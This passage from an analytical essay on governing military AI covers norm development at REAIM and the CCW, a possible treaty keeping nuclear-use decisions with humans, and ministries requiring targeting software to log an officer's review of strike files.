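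Other scholars cited in the study argue that existing humanitarian and human rights law is enough, and that seeking new norms draws attention away from applying it. This objection is stronger against a text that merely repeats that international law applies than against one that specifies what the law leaves open, such as how long an officer must spend checking.

Researchers also disagree about who can turn norms into rules. The CIGI study gives companies and technical bodies a considerable role, since their standards can constrain what armies do. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that many kinds of organisation take part in AI diplomacy, but concludes that states still set the agenda and decide what the texts contain and how to carry them out. The Montreux case supports both views, because companies signed the code but their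 government customers gave them a strong reason to follow it.

Afina and Mannsperger report that South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, has described REAIM as an incubator for "gradual norm development". They also report doubts about a forum outside the UN that not every state attends. A small forum can still produce a text that others take up later, as the Montreux process did with its original 17 states. But REAIM would need a more powerful body or a group of large customers to adopt its work, and so far the General Assembly has mainly borrowed REAIM's vocabulary.

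### The likeliest first rule

Talks on autonomous weapons are the furthest along procedurally, because the CCW has a text and a mandate to develop it. However, Russia and the United States can each block a binding protocol there. Brazil had proposed starting negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in November that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

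A rule that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons seems a more plausible candidate for the first binding rule that the major powers would accept. Short wording already exists, and five nuclear-armed states have accepted the principle in some form. The US Congress also stated as policy in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the rule would require the nuclear powers to give up little, so they might accept it without inspections.

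The case against it is that these governments have shown no wish to be legally bound, and none of them voted for even the non-binding resolution 80/23. A treaty would probably begin with a deal between two or more nuclear powers, as the space treaty did, rather than with a demand from the General Assembly. Such a treaty would not help an officer reviewing a strike on a house.

The first binding rule on the officer would most plausibly come from her own ministry and concern records. A government that endorsed the Pathways could use its next contract to require targeting software to log when an officer opened each file, what she looked at and whether she refused. The Montreux case shows that government customers can enforce this kind of condition, and according to the CIGI study, traceability is feasible to verify. The ministry would not need American or Russian consent, and keeping a log would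 hardly slow down a strike. The log would not reserve any decision for the officer, but if the ministry later ordered her to look at the footage first, an inspector could use the log to check whether she had.
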